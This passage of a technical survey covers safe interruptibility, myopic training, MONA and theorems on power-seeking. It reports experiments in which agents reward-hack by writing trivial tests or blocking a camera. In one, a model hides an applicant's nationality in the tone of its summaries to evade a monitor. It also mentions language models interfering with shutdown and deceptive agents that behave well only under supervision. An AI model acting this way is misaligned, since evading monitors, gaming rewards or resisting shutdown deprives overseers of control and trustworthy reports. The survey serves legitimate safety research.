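Interruptions can also affect what an agent learns through its reward. Many roboticists design rewards this way on purpose, because a human who stops a robot has usually seen it make a mistake. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) give the robot a reward of −1 for every emergency stop and 0 otherwise. Their method, an off-policy variant of Q-learning, learns to avoid stops because this reward makes them part of the task. They also show that learning only to avoid stops can fail.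 In a simulated landing task, the supervisor stopped the craft when it descended too fast near the ground, and an earlier method that only avoided stops learned to stay away from the ground.

When several learners share an environment, interrupting one changes the environment of the others. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, for fear of a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, and Adam can no longer brake safely, even when the road is snowy. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that Q-learning does not prevent this kind of effect when each agent learns only about its own actions.

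Their remedy is to tell every learner whenever any of them is interrupted, and to discard the experience from that step. Discarding experience is generally risky. If a program deleted every record of a robot arriving in the east corridor, the robot would learn that the corridor can't be reached. The remedy avoids this because, in Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, the decision to interrupt doesn't depend on how the step turns out.

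El Mhamdi and colleagues also proposed a definition of safe interruptibility that makes no reference to the best policy. It requires that the learner keep exploring everything and that interruptions not change any update, given the current state, action and values. This definition looks more useful for neural networks, since one can check an update rule without proving that it converges.

However, interruptions still change which states the learner visits, and El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that a network may overfit to the states that interruptions push it into. Suppose a robot's network can't distinguish two places, so it gives both the same estimate for driving on. Driving on is actually worth 1 in one place and 3 in the other, and turning back is worth 1.5 in both. If the robot visits the two places equally often, the estimate settles at 2 and the robot drives on. If nurses' interruptions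 keep sending it to the place where driving on is worth 1, so that four visits in five are there, the estimate settles at 1.4 and the robot turns back in both places, even though no update took the interruptions into account.

A table would store the two values separately. El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest training the network more often on experience from long after the last interruption. They expect this to solve the problem but did not test it. The grid in *AI Safety Gridworlds* was too small to be a serious test, so it is unclear how indifferent to interruptions Rainbow would remain in a large environment.

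### Language-model agents

The theorem does not cover policy-gradient methods, so it doesn't show whether a typical language-model agent will ignore interruptions or resist them. The closest experimental evidence is A2C's behavior at the off switch, but that experiment used a tiny grid in which interruptions were frequent, greatly reduced the agent's reward and were easy to prevent.

A policy-gradient method can teach an agent to avoid interruptions without the agent touching an off switch. Suppose a coding agent posts a progress note in half of its training runs, and an operator reads the notes and stops half of the runs that have one. Stopped runs get a reward of 0 and finished runs get 1. Runs with a note then average 0.5 and runs without one average 1, so the baseline, which is the average over all runs, is 0.75. The method weights each action by its reward minus the baseline, so posting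 a note gets an average weight of −0.25 and staying silent gets 0.25. Training therefore makes the notes rarer, which gives the operator fewer chances to step in.

A developer might try to fix this by leaving the interrupted steps out of the update. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated drone trained with PPO. The steps that a supervisor controls no longer directly change the drone's policy. This resembles the repair of Sarsa but is less thorough. The drone's value estimates still include the supervised steps, and its earlier actions still get credit or blame for what happens during an interruption. The coding agent posted its note before the operator stopped it, so leaving out the later steps would not lead it to post notes again.

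Conrad and colleagues aimed instead to make the drone fly well after it regains control. They found that an interruption disturbs the drone's memory and makes later collisions more likely. Their best design reduced those collisions by 74 percent. A language-model agent also has a kind of memory, since it rereads the text of its session at every step, so a record of an interruption can influence what it does next. This cannot happen to a Q-learner whose state leaves out the past.

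Discarding the stopped runs would work for the coding agent, because the operator chose them at random. If she stopped only the runs that were going badly, the remaining runs would make posting a note look better than it is. Leike and colleagues mention another proposal, by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, to continue the interrupted episode in a simulation so that the agent receives the reward it would have earned without the interruption. This is easier to arrange for a coding task than for a hospital corridor, but the simulation has to register any harm the operator was trying to prevent.

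Policy-gradient learners also respond to overridden actions. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE on a choice between three options with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, in an environment that tended to execute whichever options the policy made unlikely. Q-learning always chose the best option and averaged −0.46, while an evolution strategy exploited the reversal and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices between the best and the middle option and averaged −0.54, so it neither ignored the interference nor made good use of it. Langlois and Everitt left describing its behavior precisely to future work.

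Human feedback can teach an agent not to avoid interruptions, regardless of its update rule. *Parenting* (2019) describes an agent that learned from a person's judgments of its behavior in a similar off-switch grid. The person would never favor a clip in which the agent avoided an interruption. After 50 queries, the agent's preferred policy did not press the button in any of 100 trials. Developers also train language models on human judgments, but this protects the switch only if the people judging can recognize an attempt to avoid it, which is much harder in a long session of computer commands than on a small grid with a purple button.

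Developers could also train a language model with a Q-learning objective, which would bring it closer to the theorem's assumptions. The model would still see only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it could not meet the requirement to try every action in every state. Multi-step returns and mistakes in recording the executed action could let interruptions affect what the model learns, as they can with Rainbow.

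In many training tasks, such as solving mathematics problems, nobody interrupts the model, so it has no interruptions to learn from, whatever the update rule. Yet in recent experiments some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. A model might do this because training rewarded it for finishing tasks, or because its training data described agents that resist being switched off. Orseau and Armstrong's theorem does not rule out either cause, because it covers only the bias that interruptions introduce during learning.

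## Agents trained to care only about immediate reward

A learner has a reason to avoid its off switch only if a shutdown would reduce its future reward. An engineer can remove that reason by setting the discount factor γ to 0, which makes the learner myopic. In Orseau and Armstrong's two-state example, a myopic agent would choose a reward of 1 over staying out of the operator's reach for a reward of 0.9, because the operator's later actions don't affect either immediate reward.

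The same argument applies to programs that influence people. Suppose a news recommender gets a reward of 1 for each click. A user clicks on a balanced article 50 percent of the time and on an inflammatory one 40 percent of the time, but seeing the inflammatory article raises the chance of a click on each of the next ten visits from 50 to 80 percent. On average, showing the inflammatory article loses 0.1 clicks now and gains 3 later. A recommender that counts future clicks will show the inflammatory article, while a myopic one will show the balanced article.

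The myopic recommender would still show inflammatory articles if they got more immediate clicks, and users' tastes would shift as a result. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) therefore distinguish removing an incentive for a behavior from prohibiting the behavior, which may still occur by accident even without the incentive.

The argument for myopia also assumes that the learning rule is the only thing selecting the agent's behavior. With γ at 0, the rule strengthens an action only because of the reward that follows immediately, so it never favors an action for its later effects. In practice, engineers also compare training runs, drop the bad ones and copy the good ones, and this selection could favor agents that choose actions for their later effects.

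### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built a very small environment to test this. It is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player always does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the agent's opponent is its own previous action, which it can't see. Its rewards are:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
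|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose the agent cooperated in the last round. Defecting now earns 0.5 and cooperating earns 0. But if the agent defects, either action in the next round earns 1 less than it would have after cooperation. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A truly myopic agent should still defect every time. An agent that cooperates is giving up immediate reward to improve its future situation, which myopia is supposed to prevent.

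The learner had a single parameter, which set its probability of defecting. REINFORCE adjusted this parameter with the discount factor γ set to 0. On its own, this learner almost always passed the test.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method for tuning a learner's settings, while keeping the rewards and the discount factor the same. This method trains many learners in parallel and, after a fixed number of steps called the interval, overwrites the worst-performing 20 percent with copies of the best-performing 20 percent. The copies include what the learners have learned as well as their settings. The method also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With this outer loop, the agents often cooperated, and large populations and short intervals made cooperation more likely.

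The change happened because the outer loop scored each learner only on its reward in the last round of the interval. By then, a steady cooperator was earning 0 and a steady defector −0.5. The outer loop therefore copied the cooperator, even though REINFORCE pushed each learner toward defection.

Surprisingly, this happened even when the interval was a single round. Krueger and colleagues explain it with an example of five learners that all start out cooperating and don't learn between rounds. If one switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 and the outer loop copies it over a second learner. In the next round, the second learner earns 0.5, but the first earns −0.5 because it defected in the previous round. The outer loop copies the second over the first, which changes nothing because both already defect. In the third round, both defectors earn −0.5 while the three cooperators earn 0, so the outer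 loop starts replacing defectors with cooperators. If we continue the example with the payoffs in the table, all five are cooperating again after the fifth round.

The agents also learned to cooperate when Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with REINFORCE as the outer loop, to maximize total reward over the interval, but only with intervals longer than one round. They found a similar problem in a prediction task. The learner had to predict two random numbers with an average of zero, and guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other perfectly predictable at the next step. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces it later. The learner almost never guessed this high under ordinary training, but often did under population-based training.

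### A myopic Q-learner that cooperates

Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning with γ set to 0 and no outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, and longer runs of 50,000 steps showed the same behavior.

The failures occurred because the agent could not see its previous action. It valued defecting and cooperating separately, each at the average reward it had received for that action. It chose at random a tenth of the time, so it took the action it valued less in about one round in 20. When it mostly cooperated, its rare defections earned 0.45 on average, so the value of defecting slowly rose until the agent switched to mostly defecting. Its defections then earned −0.45 on average, and because it was defecting in about 19 rounds out of 20, the value of defecting fell quickly and the agent went back to cooperating. In the runs that failed, both values stayed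 near −0.07.

The convergence theorem for Q-learning assumes the learner can see the state, which here is the previous action. A table with separate values for the two states would show that defecting is better by 0.5 in both. This failure is also less worrying than the one with population-based training because it required an unusual start, in which Krueger and colleagues gave the agent an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and put it in the cooperative state. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect.

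### Swapping environments, and a simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which the learners rotate through separate copies of the environment, moving at every step. A learner that cooperates then loses reward by doing so, while the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so cooperating no longer gives a learner an advantage in the outer loop. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, except in a population of 10 learners with an interval of one round, which still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. With swapping, none of the Q-learners cooperated most of the time.

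The remedy failed in a more complicated environment, a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increases their interest in its topic. Users who like what they see visit more often, and the others visit less often. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks, and its training does not reward it for changing the audience. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders, and repeated the trials with population-based training that selected for accuracy every ten steps.

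With population-based training as the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner. The audience and its interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. Some change was inevitable, because Krueger and colleagues had built the site so that recommendations affect users. Greater accuracy alone might also lead a recommender to change its audience more, so the researchers compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Those trained with the outer loop had caused more change than those trained without it when accuracy was above 60 percent, but less when accuracy was low.

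Context swapping had no significant effect on this extra change. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit the problem, because the 20 copies of the site develop different audiences and a recommender that works for one may not work for another. The same would presumably be true of real websites. The simulation is too crude to show how large the effect would be on a real website, and the result held only when audiences changed faster than individual interests.

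### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Myopia has an obvious cost. A delivery robot with γ at 0 gets no credit for entering a corridor that leads to a patient, because the reward comes later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the myopia and have an overseer supply the foresight. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the agent maximizes

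r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. To train a neural network this way, a developer cuts each episode into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and applies an ordinary policy-gradient update.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in an unwanted way through several steps that only work together. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. Their proof uses a diagram of causes and effects, in which an agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action through that thing to a reward it is maximizing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state, but in MONA they end with the current step's reward and approval. The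 agent still has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, and the same rewards for both methods. The methods differed only in whether a reward for the second step also reinforced the first.

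In the coding environment, the model first writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes a program. It gets a reward for tests that are correct, even if they are too easy, and a larger one for a program that passes them. After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way had learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, its test used a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model's program sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA scored lower than ordinary training on the tests the models wrote, but higher on independent tests.

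The loan environment tests whether a model will hide information from a monitor. The model summarizes a loan application and then uses only the summary to decide whether to accept the application. A second model penalizes any mention of nationality in the summary. In the artificial data, the correct decision matches the applicant's nationality every time and matches their cash flow 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

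With ordinary training, the model scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English, the nationality marked for rejection in the data. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference. The researchers ran each method five times.

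The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should deliver only one. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then deliver both. If the intended solution takes 6 steps and the camera-blocking solution takes 15, they earn 0.94 and 1.85 respectively.

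In data that Farquhar and colleagues released, ordinary PPO learned the trick and ended up cheating in 91.5 percent of cases, while PPO with MONA never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9 percent. They also started MONA training from a policy that always cheated, and the policy unlearned the trick. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training reinforces, since an agent that already cheats can't have failed to discover how.

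They also tried a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but never settled on it, so they couldn't use the environment to test whether MONA prevents it.

### What the overseer may look at

MONA's safety depends on the overseer judging an action by how promising it looks, without checking how it turns out. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when approval depends on results. In the loan environment, they gave each summary to a separate model that wasn't being trained, and used the reward for that model's decision as the approval. The agent was still myopic, but it learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the other model's decisions followed the tone.

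One of their theorems suggests why. If the overseer's approval of each action equals the true value of what follows under the best policy, a MONA agent learns a policy that is optimal for the original reward over the whole episode. They present this as proof that MONA can perform well, but the theorem holds for any reward, including one that an agent can inflate by blocking a camera. If the approval perfectly predicted a faulty reward, a myopic agent would learn the same cheating as an ordinary one. Setting γ to 0 is therefore not enough, because the protection also depends on the overseer not foreseeing, or not approving of, the steps that lead to a hack.

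The overseer's limits also limit the agent. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than ordinary training. Their example is AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol. The move baffled expert players but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer judging it at the time would probably have marked it down. An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer somewhat. If approval reflects how well an expert would do from the next state onward, the resulting agent does at least as well as the expert.

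Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they would first try better monitoring. They think it is most useful when developers can't fully trust either their measure of the outcome or their ability to judge the steps toward it. Each step must be small enough that the overseer can evaluate it and that it can't do unacceptable harm by itself. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within one step. In the coding environment, for example, a model could still write a program that just lists the expected answers to its tests.

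They also found no general proof that a shorter horizon is safer. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead collects 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead collects −91. A myopic agent can also reach the first step of a hack by luck and then take the remaining steps.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated whether a move was part of intended behavior or cheating, and the difference between their estimates served as the approval. The best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has few chances to cheat, so the experiment doesn't settle whether MONA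 stays both safe and useful with an imperfect overseer. Farquhar and colleagues had tested one kind of imperfection by adding random noise to the approval, and their agents then needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

### Selection outside the learning rule

Krueger and colleagues' agents and MONA agents both learn from immediate reward, but only Krueger's also went through population-based training. The argument for myopia assumes that immediate reward alone shapes the agent, so it leaves out this outer optimization loop. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA's training to make that assumption nearly true. Rewards never reinforced earlier steps, and they chose settings that worked for both methods they compared, without tuning them to maximize a particular score.

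A developer could easily undo this. Suppose a company trains ten coding models with MONA and keeps the one whose programs pass the highest percentage of the tests that model wrote. One model writes thorough tests and passes 80 percent of them, while another happens to write easy tests and passes them all. The company's choice favors the easy tests even though MONA's training didn't. A website has the same problem if it tries out several recommenders for a month and keeps the one that gets the most clicks.

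The company needs to compare its models in situations none of them has influenced, for instance by having all ten write programs for tests that someone else wrote. Judging the models on a single step wouldn't solve the problem. Population-based training scored its learners on one round, and cooperators still won because their earlier actions had improved that round.

A language model's earlier training also produces behavior that the MONA objective doesn't control. In one loan experiment with ordinary reinforcement learning, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the model earned extra reward for mentioning nationality. It still avoided the subject and hid the information in its tone. They suspect it was reluctant to mention nationality before the experiment. A model could bring a habit of planning ahead into MONA training in the same way. Farquhar and colleagues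 acknowledge this risk, which Richard Ngo had raised in 2020, and say that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning would add.

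## Power-seeking in optimal policies and in trained agents

The theorems about interruption and myopia describe learners that turn out safe. By contrast, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many environments, the best policy for most reward functions keeps the agent's options open, which usually means avoiding shutdown. This would be a safety problem if it carries over to the systems people build.

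Before there was a proof, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Skeptics such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun suspected that people were projecting human instincts onto machines. Turner and colleagues wanted to know whether the tendency follows from the structure of an agent's environment, without assuming any instincts.

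### One end state against three

Suppose a robot can either shut down permanently or continue to a junction, where it can enter any of three rooms and stay there. Each state, including shutdown, gets a random reward, drawn independently from the same distribution. A robot that cares only about the long run will choose the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four end states is equally likely to be that one, and three of them lie beyond the junction, so continuing is the best choice three times in four.

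A less patient robot has a weaker tendency to avoid shutdown. A myopic robot compares only the shutdown state with the junction, and each is better half the time. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, continuing is better with probability 1/2 + γ/4, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, that is 72.5 percent.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the reward per step that an agent can expect from then on, averaged over many possible goals, if it acts perfectly for each:

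POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the value of the best policy starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already in s and can't control that reward. E is the average over reward functions, and the fraction in front turns a total into an average per step. With evenly spread rewards, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the robot has to take whatever reward it finds there. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random draws.

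The best policies don't always lead toward power defined in this way. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The action that leads to more power is the best choice only a third of the time.

### What "most" ranges over

An early version of the theorem assumed independent random rewards, as in the example, but engineers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues later replaced this assumption with a claim about rearrangements.

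Suppose an engineer gives a reward of 10 for shutting down and 5, 2 and 0 for the three rooms. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four end states. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and in the other 18 a robot that cares about the long run continues. The same count holds for any four different numbers. In the theorem, "most reward functions" means that for every reward function, at least half of the rearrangements that aren't tied favor keeping options open. Each rearrangement counts equally, even if an engineer would be unlikely to choose it.

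The proof takes each assignment that makes shutdown the best end state and swaps the rewards of shutdown and the first room. The first room is then the best end state. Two different assignments are still different after the swap, so at least as many assignments favor continuing as favor shutdown.

In a larger environment, an agent passes through many states, and swapping two rewards may not be enough. The general theorem therefore requires a symmetry in which the agent's options after continuing include a copy of its options after shutting down, with the states relabeled. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is often hard to meet when later rewards count for less. It is easier to meet for agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time, because only the states they keep returning to matter. Shutdown is one such state, and most environments have many others.

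By the same counting argument, a robot of this kind will tend not to settle in any particular spot on the floor. It may still drive across that spot, but it tends to avoid shutdown altogether because it can't come out of shutdown again.

The theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also point out that designers try to specify good rewards, so some rearrangements are more likely than others.

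### Agents that are not optimal

Two later papers each weakened an assumption and checked whether the result still held, much as Weisberg's procedure for robustness analysis recommends. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) weakened the assumption that agents are optimal, since trained agents rarely are.

One example is a simplified moment in Pac-Man, where the player can run into a ghost and die, or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have values of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table compares four rules across the six possible orders.

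| Rule for choosing an outcome | Orders in which a fruit is likelier than the ghost |
|---|---|
| Choose the highest value | 4 of 6 |
| Choose the lowest value | 4 of 6 |
| Choose at random | 6 of 6 |
| Always choose the ghost | 0 of 6 |

An agent that picks the worst outcome survives as often as one that picks the best. The result therefore depends on a property that Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability, not on optimality. A rule is retargetable if, whenever it favors the ghost, rearranging the values can make it favor a fruit. The rule that always picks the ghost lacks this property because it ignores the values.

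Their theorem also sets a minimum for how many rearrangements favor the larger set of outcomes. If every input favoring the smaller set has n rearrangements that favor the larger set, and no two of these coincide, then at least n times as many rearrangements favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. For the robot with one shutdown state and three rooms, n is 3, which again gives three in four. The original theorem guaranteed only half.

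A whole training process can count as a rule of this kind, with the reward function as its input. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are rare and hard to reach. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for the items it holds at the end. DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no change to the rewards can send it elsewhere. If a learner can explore three more rooms but stays in the first for a key, swapping the key's reward with that of a sword in another room will make it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm that explores far better, to be more retargetable still.

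This suggests that weak agents may be harmless only because they are weak, and that the theorem would apply better as training methods improve. But Turner and Tadepalli reached this conclusion by analyzing the algorithms, and they describe the link between capability and retargetability as speculation. They also expect a process that converges to a power-seeking rule to show the same tendency after some finite time, but they did not prove this or estimate the time.

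The count also depends on whether the rearranged rewards belong to actions or to the situations the agent eventually reaches. Suppose only one of five actions at the start of the game keeps the agent alive. If the rewards belong to actions and the agent picks the action with the highest reward, it dies under four in five rearrangements, but if they belong to the situations it eventually reaches, it survives under most of them. A developer can't tell which count applies to a network without knowing what the network's choices depend on.

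Turner and Tadepalli left open whether this holds for trained networks. They suspect that different reward functions would instill different internal goals, and that a capable agent would plan toward whichever goal it acquired. They also acknowledge Turner's separate argument that a trained network need not pursue its reward.

### Goals that fit the training data

Training rules out many goals, so counting every rearrangement of a reward function makes little sense. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) counted only what they call "training-compatible" goals, those for which the agent's behavior in training was the best possible.

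An experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues shows that several goals can be consistent with the same training. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the end of the level during training, so reaching the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

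Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent that arrives in a new situation and can either shut down or continue. They assume it can no longer reach any state it visited in training. The rewards a goal assigns to the new states then don't affect how well the goal fits the training data, so the swapping argument works again. If there are n suitable places the agent could go instead of shutting down, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favor continuing. This lower bound is 75 percent with three places and 99 percent with 99.

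A place is suitable if the agent can keep returning to it and the discounted number of visits is more than 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a room where the robot can stay forever is suitable if the robot can get there within 22 steps. With a factor of 0.99, the limit is 459 steps, so a more patient agent has more reasons not to shut down.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like others to relax. One is that no reward is negative. In their model, the agent receives the reward for shutdown once but can collect the reward for a room repeatedly, so continuing is attractive. In many practical tasks, the agent instead loses a point at every step. If it has nothing left to gain, it would do best to shut down at once.

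Their proof also reintroduces the assumption of optimality, since the agent must act perfectly for the goal it has learned. That may not matter much, because the argument requires only an agent that changes its choice when the rewards change. But the two papers don't automatically combine into a theorem about imperfect agents with realistic goals, for the reason Räz gave about models that each avoid a different false assumption.

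The most doubtful assumption is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible ones. This treats a goal as a table with a separate reward for each state, so that training on some states leaves the rewards for the others undetermined. But a neural network uses the same weights in every state, so what it learns in some states carries over to new ones. Training had not determined whether the CoinRun agent would pursue the coin or the end of the level. In new levels it kept running to the end, as it had in training, rather than behaving as though the rewards there were random.

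Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in fundamentally different ways, and so behave differently on new data. This supports Krakovna and Kramar's premise that good performance in training doesn't reveal an agent's goal, but it gives no reason to think that all the goals compatible with that performance are equally likely.

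### Doubts about counting goals

Turner came to doubt that his theorems were very informative about trained networks. He had defended the study of optimal policies against Richard Ngo, who argued that the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, and that researchers could learn little about agents with limited skill by reasoning about it. Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right. He still thought the theorems were informative about goals that an agent represents internally and plans with, but not about policies that are optimal for a training reward.

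One reader of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a later post by Turner, defended the use of ideal learners. The reader argued that if an AI is misaligned even when its learning works perfectly, imperfect learning is unlikely to fix it, just as errors in the equations are unlikely to get a rocket to the moon. This is a fair reply when a theorem shows that the designers' actual reward leads to disaster. But the power-seeking theorems show only that most rearrangements of a reward function favor continuing, and the designers' actual reward may be one of those that favor shutdown.

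Thorstad (2026) supports this objection with an example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Suppose a person could help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. In 18 of the 24 ways to assign these four values to the four outcomes, one of the crimes has the highest value. But it would be absurd to conclude that this person was lucky not to be a criminal, or that thinking of more crimes would make the person more likely to commit one. The person's values came from an upbringing that did not make all 24 assignments equally likely. Thorstad thinks the same is true of an intelligent agent with reasonably good training.

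In another of Thorstad's examples, engineers replace the shutdown state with a large group of connected states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move around in Dreamland but can never leave, and it only does harmless things there, like counting sheep. Suppose Dreamland has 97 states and there are still three rooms. By the same count as before, the best end state is in Dreamland 97 percent of the time, so most agents should choose to go there. If this prediction is right, engineers have an easy way to make agents harmless. It could be wrong, presumably because a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, but then counting states was never a good way to predict what agents do.

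The example shows a weakness in counting states, because the count depends on how finely someone chooses to divide the world. An agent may also be indifferent among most of the states outside Dreamland. A model of a hospital could list a thousand arrangements of the waiting-room chairs as separate states, but a delivery robot has no reason to prefer one arrangement to another.

Thorstad also objects more broadly that the theorems don't show that AI systems will disempower humanity, as people conclude from them. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an agent that values its options might not value them enough to cause a catastrophe. The theorems concern whether an agent avoids shutdown, and a robot could do that by leaving the room. His objection seems correct, and Turner and colleagues don't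 claim to have proved more. But it is less reassuring for a developer whose immediate concern is whether the off switch works.

He argues less convincingly that language models already understand human values too well to go badly wrong. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research. This shows that the model could recognize the objection, but a model's description of what it would do is weak evidence of what it does when it has tools and a task to finish.

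### Random desires and near-absolute power

Other philosophers have asked what follows if an agent's desires really are random. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that instrumental rationality still favors some kinds of choices, including those that leave less to chance. In a simple case, an agent has three options and values each possible outcome at a random number between 0 and 1. Two of the options lead to a known outcome, and the third is a coin toss between two other outcomes. Each certain option is best about 35 percent of the time, and the coin toss only 29 percent, because the average of two values is less likely to be extreme than a single value.

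Gallow also finds a bias toward keeping one's present desires, as Bostrom had suggested. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

According to Thorstad, Gallow's agents may tend to preserve their options, which agrees with Turner and colleagues. But Gallow doubts that this would lead them to disempower people, because a world with fewer agents to deal with may offer fewer options. He concludes that nobody can show agents will seek power in a troubling way without assuming more about their goals.

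In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea of convergence. He thinks there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that the claim often fails to predict what an agent will do, because the agent's options can't be ranked by power. For instance, one choice may give a robot access to a hospital's pharmacy and another access to its laboratory. Each lets the robot do things the other doesn't, so knowing that it prefers more power doesn't help predict which it will choose. The prediction becomes stronger if one option offers absolute or near-absolute power, since that would include the pharmacy, the laboratory and everything else.

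On this view, the theorems may be least useful for the systems that engineers can easily test, because those systems rarely have such an option. Tarsney doesn't defend the whole argument that power-seeking makes advanced AI catastrophically dangerous.

### The goals that training produces

The power-seeking results depend less on optimality than the first paper's title suggested. They now depend mainly on the assumption about which goals training produces and how often.

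In the example with 24 rearrangements, 18 favor continuing. The theorem is true however often training produces each one, but the share of agents that avoid shutdown can vary. If all 24 are equally likely, 75 percent of agents will avoid shutdown. If 90 percent of training runs produce one of the six that favor shutdown, only 10 percent will. The share could also be higher than 75 percent if training mostly rewards agents for finishing long tasks and shutdown always prevents them from finishing.

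Thorstad expects training to favor acceptable goals, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how it could favor harmful ones. A highly capable agent with harmful goals would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalize misbehavior. It would therefore earn high rewards, and training would reinforce the harmful goals that had led it to behave well. Neither argument is a theorem, and both depend on how a particular kind of training shapes a particular kind of network.

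Some language models have interfered with a shutdown, which proves that training can produce this behavior but not that counting goals explains it. A better test would train many networks with different rewards, then give each one a new situation where it could shut down or go to one of several places. Krakovna and Kramar's bound implies that at least 50 percent should avoid shutting down if there is one other suitable place, 75 percent if there are three and 90 percent if there are nine. If the networks instead choose based on how the new places resemble those seen in training, adding more places of the same kind should make little difference.

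## Universal agents that defer to a mentor, and their computable versions

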